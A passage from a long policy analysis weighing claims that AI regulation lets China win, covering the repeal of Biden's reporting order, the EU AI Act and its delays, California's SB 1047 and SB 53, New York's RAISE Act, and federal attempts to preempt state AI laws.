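American progress sped up while the order was in force. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose almost 13 points in six months, from about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December. In the eleven months after o1, nearly all of them after the order's repeal, the top score rose 11 points. The invention of reasoning models explains much of the earlier jump, so these figures are not evidence that the order helped, but they make it hard to argue that it did serious damage.

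R1 is a particularly poor example because an American start-up that built the same model with the same equipment would have had nothing to report under the order. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a twenty-fifth of the reporting threshold. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, the model R1 is built on. That is far too few chips to count as a reportable cluster.

The best evidence for Sacks is the timing of two changes, which could suggest that the order mattered. In 2024, the only full year the order was in force, the American lead almost vanished on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval and shrank on MMMU. After the repeal, China's lag grew again, to about eight months by December 2025.

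Part of the narrowing occurred because the best models were approaching the maximum score on MMLU and MATH. The rest probably owes more to how quickly Chinese companies adopted American methods than to a few weeks of paperwork. Those companies' later difficulties probably stem more from a shortage of chips.

A more careful version of the argument is that the order may have done harm by making investors fear that reporting was a first step towards licensing, so that they put their money elsewhere. That is possible, but the large American laboratories raised record sums in 2024, and R1 is not evidence for or against it.

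Sacks also had a financial interest in the matter. Transformer lists xAI, which was about to cross the reporting threshold, among his investments. His inference would be just as weak if he had no financial interest.

### What replaced the order

The Trump administration ended the duty to report but kept some of the testing. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the institute access to their new models before and after release, and the institute tested OpenAI's o1 under these agreements. They did not depend on the reporting duty, so they remained in place after it was repealed.

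In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations" had too long been used "under the guise of national security." The center's new instructions were to assess foreign models, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies, and concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing for the most serious dangers therefore continued.

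The work continued with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that, combined with another attack, could let someone take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is a single case that the company chose to publish, but outside testing made the product safer with almost no delay.

CAISI's studies of Chinese models also became evidence about the race. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

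The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan made more than 90 recommendations, including that agencies remove rules that hinder AI, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI themselves. Fortune (2026) credits it with dismantling many regulations on AI research, but the plan itself only made recommendations, and the main federal duty on frontier developers had ended six months earlier.

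It also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, that the government fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The administration had cited the AI race to justify the repeal, but it kept much of the earlier safety agenda, limited to the parts that placed no obligation on AI developers.

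The government lost the power to require information from unwilling companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced testing agreements by the time of the renaming. xAI had not, although its Grok 3 was the kind of model Biden's order was written to cover. According to Fortune (2026), the idea of a federal review before release returned in May 2026, when Trump at first backed away from a new order under pressure from technology investors.

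## Europe's AI Act and the fear of falling behind

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can demand information from the companies that build the most powerful models and fine those that refuse. The US government gave up this power in January 2025. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties for these models out of the Act because they feared that European developers would fall further behind the United States and China.

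### The dispute over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft dealt mainly with uses of AI. It banned a few practices and set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but hardly addressed the general-purpose models that such software might run on.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of those models, then usually called foundation models. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Each developer would have had to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register its model in an EU database.

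Two weeks later more than 150 executives objected in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*. They wrote that the bill would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" and open a productivity gap with the United States. They did not mention China. They agreed that the EU must enforce safety testing before new models come out, but they wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body.

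One of the organisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. The letter lists him only as a former minister, although he was also a co-founder of Mistral, a Paris start-up that builds language models. In office he had said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites a reported value of €23 million for his Mistral shares. The stake gave him a reason to change his mind, but AI had also changed since then with the release of ChatGPT.

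Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2023). A capable model differs from a programming language in an important way, because it can write the malware itself.

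Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, made the same case in Berlin. Between June and November 2023 it met 12 times with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

On November 9, opposition from France, Germany and Italy to any rules for foundation models broke up a negotiating session. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected the idea: "We cannot close our eyes to the risks" (quoted in Meyer's *Europe's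 quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

Negotiators reached a deal in December, after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament | France, Germany and Italy | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with safety duties | All foundation models | None by law | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Main safety duties | Assess and reduce a wide range of risks | Follow a code of conduct | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
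| Information | Documentation, summary of copyrighted training data | Technical data sheets | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Parliament won binding duties on models, but the three governments got the heaviest duties limited to a few developers, who can show compliance by following a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for Big Tech and noted that only GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time. Mistral's Large 2, released in July 2024, was also above it, according to Epoch AI's estimate that the model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

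Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. President Emmanuel Macron was less satisfied, saying days after the deal that France was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and that Britain would not face the same restrictions (Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023)).

### Draghi, Vance and the request for a delay

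In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made the most influential argument that Europe was falling behind. In a report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, he wrote that American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. He called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. He also criticised regulation, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. But the AI Act had entered into force only the month before and none of its duties yet applied, so it could have caused the gap he described only through companies' expectations.

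At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*) and said America would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. His government had an obvious interest, because the Act covers anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they are based. This broad coverage also weakens the European race argument, because American and Chinese rivals cannot avoid the Act's duties without giving up European customers.

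In a letter on July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. Mensch signed, as did the heads of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML. General Catalyst, an American investor in Mistral, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) said the companies were worried about keeping up with China and the United States, but the letter mentions only "global competition" and neither country.

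The signatories also made the practical complaint that the duties for general-purpose models were due to start in a month, but the Commission still had not published the code of practice explaining how to meet them. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted a delay too, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. Poland raised the idea of a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years.

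The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). The code came out on July 10 and the duties took effect on August 2. In September Draghi said these first stages had gone fairly smoothly but asked for a pause on the high-risk rules.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

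In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Parliament approved the AI part on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Date as adopted |
|---|---|---|
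| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
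| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was practical. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules, which threatened to raise companies' costs significantly. The companies had been right about that. Politicians also talked about competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the omnibus to Draghi's report, among others, and quotes a Cypriot minister calling it a step towards "a more competitive European Union."

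The EU postponed its main rules on uses of AI and kept its rules on models, which was almost the reverse of what Mistral and the three governments had wanted in 2023. They had argued for regulating uses rather than the models themselves.

Developers of the most advanced models must still tell the European Commission about them, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the dangers. California and New York later adopted similar requirements.

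Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with discussions, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", before penalising a company.

### Where European models stand

The Europeans were right that they were behind. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. By January 2025 Mistral was almost the only European start-up trying to compete with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune (2025). Aleph Alpha had stopped competing with them the year before.

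Mistral also trailed Chinese developers. It released its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium, in June 2025. By Mistral's own figures, the model solved 73.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek's R1, which was released five months earlier.

All this happened before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Investors might have stayed away because they expected the rules, but Fortune reports that Britain's well-financed start-ups faltered too, although Britain is outside the EU and has no AI Act. That weakens the explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because British companies that sell models in the EU must follow the Act and Britain kept a privacy law much like the GDPR.

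A lack of funding is a more obvious cause of Europe's lag. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion), while Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. ASML supplied €1.3 billion of Mistral's total, two months after the heads of both companies had signed the letter asking for a delay. The Act plainly did not deter ASML from investing. But Europe's small share of AI funding does not support Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets.

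Computing power is scarce in Europe too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity in its data and China had 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Running more AI supercomputers in Europe would be expensive because of electricity prices. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

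In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford attributes the wider technology gap mainly to Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Draghi gives regulation more of the blame, and some of the fragmentation he describes is itself regulatory, because companies face different national rules and regulators. Neither isolates the effect of the AI Act.

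### Products withheld and a code refused

Some companies delayed or withheld products in Europe, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after it reached most other countries, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions about it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for holding back its AI features, which reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after American ones. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that can interpret images, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main concern was reportedly whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts.

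Sam Altman of OpenAI made the clearest threat about the AI Act itself when he said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He took the threat back within days. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, predicted that no company would leave because the EU market was too big (Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*), and the large American developers have stayed.

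Most of them also signed the code of practice in 2025, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act and would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts harmful to innovation. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe down. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that refuse the code must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

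### What the rules cost

Defenders of the Act say it costs little compared with Europe's other problems. The Commission expected its whole digital omnibus to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is less than 1% of the extra investment Draghi wanted in a single year. But administrative costs do not include products that companies abandon or never start.

The best-known high estimate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that opposed the 2023 pause. In 2021 it calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It relied on a study for the Commission, which found that the high-risk rules could add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of a €170,000 AI system. The researchers behind the study objected that the think tank had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although perhaps a tenth of systems would be high-risk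 and many companies already did some of the required work. Applying the 17% to only a tenth of the spending gives about €3 billion.

Both figures predate the final law. Companies also cannot always tell which rules apply to them. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich institute, examined 106 business AI systems, classed 18% as high-risk and could not clearly classify another 40%. The institute's head had signed that year's open letter, but the finding is plausible. A company in doubt may pay for legal advice or drop a project that the law would have allowed.

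None of these estimates covers the safety duties for the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten estimated that testing under American state bills might cost a company $25 million. If the European duties cost the same, they would take about 1.3% of what Mistral raised in September 2025 and 0.2% of what Anthropic raised. Mistral's share would be more than six times as large, which supports its complaint that such rules favour large rivals. But Anthropic raised about $11 billion more than Mistral that month, which is 440 times the cost of the tests.

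## California's and New York's laws on frontier models

In August 2024, the month Europe's AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have put safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Opponents warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed a weaker law exactly a year later.

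### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. The 10²⁶ threshold was the same as in Biden's order, and by Epoch AI's estimates no model on the market that summer had reached it.

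The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

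- protect it against theft, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the model and any copies it controlled
- write a safety plan with a testing procedure, and publish it with secrets removed

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

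Under the bill, California's attorney general could sue for 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, that is $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also award damages, with no fixed limit, and order a company to act before any harm occurred. The bill required no licence and set no waiting period, so a long delay was likely only if a model looked dangerous.

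Wiener had softened the bill. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would pose no unreasonable risk, and an officer had to describe the risks under penalty of perjury, according to a letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024) that quotes it. In August lawmakers lowered the standard to "reasonable care", removed the perjury clause, added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. But they made audits stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed starting them in 2028.

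### Who said the bill would help China

Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign site, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Transformer reports that the site warned SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents made the same claim to Fortune (2024) in July.

The firm's August 2 letter to Wiener was longer and more specific. It described Chinese companies as "rapidly catching up" and called this "the worst time" for new burdens. The first claim was correct, since the gap narrowed sharply during 2024. But the firm didn't estimate how much the bill would slow anyone. It also warned that developers might leave for other countries, "including China", which was far-fetched given China's own approval rules.

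Some of the letter's other points were weak too. The firm argued that even young start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that they had raised that much, not that they had spent it on one model. It also objected that fine-tuned models had no cost threshold. But they had a compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $30 million at the price implied by the bill's main threshold, more than a small company could easily spend by accident. The firm's complaint about perjury was fairer, and lawmakers acted on it.

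OpenAI (2024) made a more cautious argument about the race in a letter of August 21. The company said that federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China", and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not claim that the bill would let China overtake the United States. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials policing dangers such as biological weapons but said little against the tests or audits themselves.

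OpenAI's preferred alternative soon failed. In its letter, OpenAI had praised Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked five months later, and a Senate bill to put the US AI Safety Institute into law, which expired when that Congress ended.

The trade groups SIIA and CTA told Newsom in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security". Meta focused on open-weight models, objecting to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. ThePrint reported that Meta also thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

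The most influential politicians who opposed the bill were California Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI" in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She reasoned that if developers were held responsible for what other people did with their models, they would stop releasing the weights, and small companies and researchers would lose access. She and seven colleagues then asked Newsom to veto the bill. They said it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

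After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with greatly improving the bill but still opposed it. They wrote that the United States led China and that its lead was "by no means guaranteed." This was the most accurate description of the gap that any opponent gave.

The opponents' best argument was also about open-weight release. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and the bill required it to consider what a modified copy might do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in its analysis of the spring version that a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts altered the model. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below the threshold, but a successor might not have been.

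If SB 1047 had led Meta to stop releasing weights, Chinese companies could have filled the gap. The bill never became law, but by 2026 Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models anyway. Had it become law, this might have happened sooner.

Opponents also repeated one another's mistakes. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the House members thought the bill forced companies to follow federal guidance, when it only told them to consider it. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill's shutdown rule would devastate open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li and the members, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. Lovely's article is one-sided, but the bill's final text supports it on both points. The shutdown rule covers only models that the developer controls.

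### What supporters answered

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum" in a 2024 letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They answered the race argument by describing the bill as "less restrictive than similar AI regulations in Europe and China." The bill was less restrictive than China's approval process for chatbots, but "similar" is doubtful because the Chinese rules mostly address other dangers.

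They responded better to the threat that companies would leave, pointing out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Wiener (2024) made the same point to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* and added that people had wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law.

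This also put Chinese companies selling in California under the same rules, but it would have made little practical difference to them because even R1 was far below the compute threshold. Opponents could fairly have said that SB 1047 would burden only American laboratories, at least at first.

They could also have cited the cost of testing. Astral Codex Ten guessed that testing would cost $25 million, which is a quarter of the cost of a model that just crosses the $100 million threshold.

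Anthropic (2024) had to weigh that cost for its own business. It first wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". In its August 21 letter, after lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments, it judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs and called the burden feasible, while admitting that it was not certain. It still worried about vague audit rules and about court orders before any harm had occurred. The letter does not mention China, which Anthropic often brings up when it argues for chip controls.

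Anthropic also predicted serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years. Nine months later it put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. This precaution is some evidence for the supporters' view of the danger, though weaker evidence than an actual attack would be.

Elon Musk's support was more surprising, because his company xAI would have had to comply. He said it was "a tough call", KQED reported, but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill" (quoted by iSideWith). xAI's Grok 3, released six months later, exceeded the bill's compute threshold.

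One part of the bill would have helped the United States against China by requiring developers to secure their models against hackers with the skills and resources of a government. Jason Matheny had called in the Senate for this kind of protection against Chinese theft. Opponents who cited the race did not weigh this benefit against the bill's costs.

### The reasons Newsom gave for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

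- The bill selected models by cost and compute instead of by actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security.
- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.
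- It might not adapt as the technology changed.
- It might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good."

Newsom did not mention China, any other rival country, or companies leaving the state in his veto message. He said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not claim that SB 1047 would cost the state that position. The closest he came to a race argument was the remark about innovation, which was part of his objection to regulating models by size.

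He also rejected OpenAI's and Lofgren's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI, and said a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren still praised the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*).

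Newsom's veto message may omit some of his reasons. In May 2024 he had warned that overregulating AI could put California in "a perilous position", and shortly before the veto he said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. He was plainly concerned about competitiveness. But if the threat from China had been his main reason, he had no obvious motive for hiding it, since members of his own party had already made that argument in public.

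His first two objections look less important because the law he signed in 2025 also selects models by compute, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the setting in which people use them. The new law differed in the weight of its duties and the amount of expert advice behind them. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, led by Li and two others, for recommendations, and in June 2025 they advised him to require more openness from developers.

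### The laws that passed

Wiener wrote the new California law, SB 53, with that advice in mind. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

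New York's RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores, began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft had also required audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

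| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Before training; published in part | Published | Published |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
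| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30%; damages extra | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The race argument continued after the bills were weakened. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer. That November, the leaders of a super PAC opposed to such laws claimed that bills like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership" (TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). The stricter version was still awaiting Hochul's signature at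 the time. In the quoted statement, the leaders did not explain how the bill would help China win.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government, which suggests it objected more to duplicate paperwork than to the duties themselves.

Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that SB 53 could help the United States keep its lead over China by improving security. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The benefit is uncertain, because a company can describe poor security and still comply with that part of the law.

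### What happened in 2026

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters in California, and none had announced that it was delaying or withholding a model because of the law. Anthropic voluntarily limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of the model's hacking ability.

In the clearest dispute under the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's published plan promised for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law, which had not delayed the release.

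American companies did not lose ground to China either. Estimates of their lead in 2026 ranged from six to nine months, compared with about eight months just before SB 53 took effect. The differences are too small and the methods too varied to show whether the law had any effect. Chip supplies, copying and AI's growing role in its own development also affected the gap during this period.

Critics who said that laws like this would let China win have so far been wrong about SB 53, but this doesn't show they were wrong about SB 1047. Lawmakers removed the parts that companies feared most, so it is not surprising that companies coped with the rest. Several companies already published safety plans before any law required it, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used too little compute to count as frontier models under SB 53.

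SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk might have mattered a great deal by 2026. CAISI's tests showed that the strongest American models could by then exploit many known browser flaws. Under the bill, a developer would have had to decide whether releasing such a model was reasonable, knowing that a court might later disagree and award damages. It might have spent a few weeks on better safeguards, which would hardly have reduced an eight-month lead. Or it might have kept the model from the public for much longer, which could have used up most of that lead.

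Europe's AI Act is a closer comparison, and the big American companies have stayed in Europe. But officials could not enforce its duties for these models until August 2026, and the Act does not let a state attorney general sue for damages, as SB 1047 would have.

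## Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, while California and New York were debating their bills on frontier models, Republicans in Congress began trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Their race argument was as much about the number of rules as the content. They said an American company could face fifty different sets of state rules while its Chinese rivals had only one.

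President Trump wrote in a November 2025 post that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later he told reporters that Chinese companies had a single place to go for approval, and that investment in America would be impossible if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states."

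Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." David Sacks warned of "a regulatory morass worse than Europe." In 2025, the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook ads about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws "will only slow American innovation."

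Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked New York's RAISE Act, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. House Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's budget bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, with exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like other technology. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican,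 said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but under its Byrd rule senators can strike out provisions that are not mainly about money. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired because opponents could now warn that states regulating AI might lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme.

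Opponents of the ban included 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The attorneys general called the ban "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms."

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. The exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and campaigners said Tennessee would lose its protections through this loophole. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30.

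Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by holding out once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted with the majority. Still, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published in Obsolete, quotes one originator of the idea calling the defeat "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy".

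### The defence bill and the executive order

In November Republican lawmakers again circulated language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Trump endorsed the idea, and 36 attorneys general objected. Party leaders dropped the proposal in early December, and House majority leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill was not the best place for it. The failure led the administration to act without Congress, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

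Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on December 11. It describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used indirect means:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
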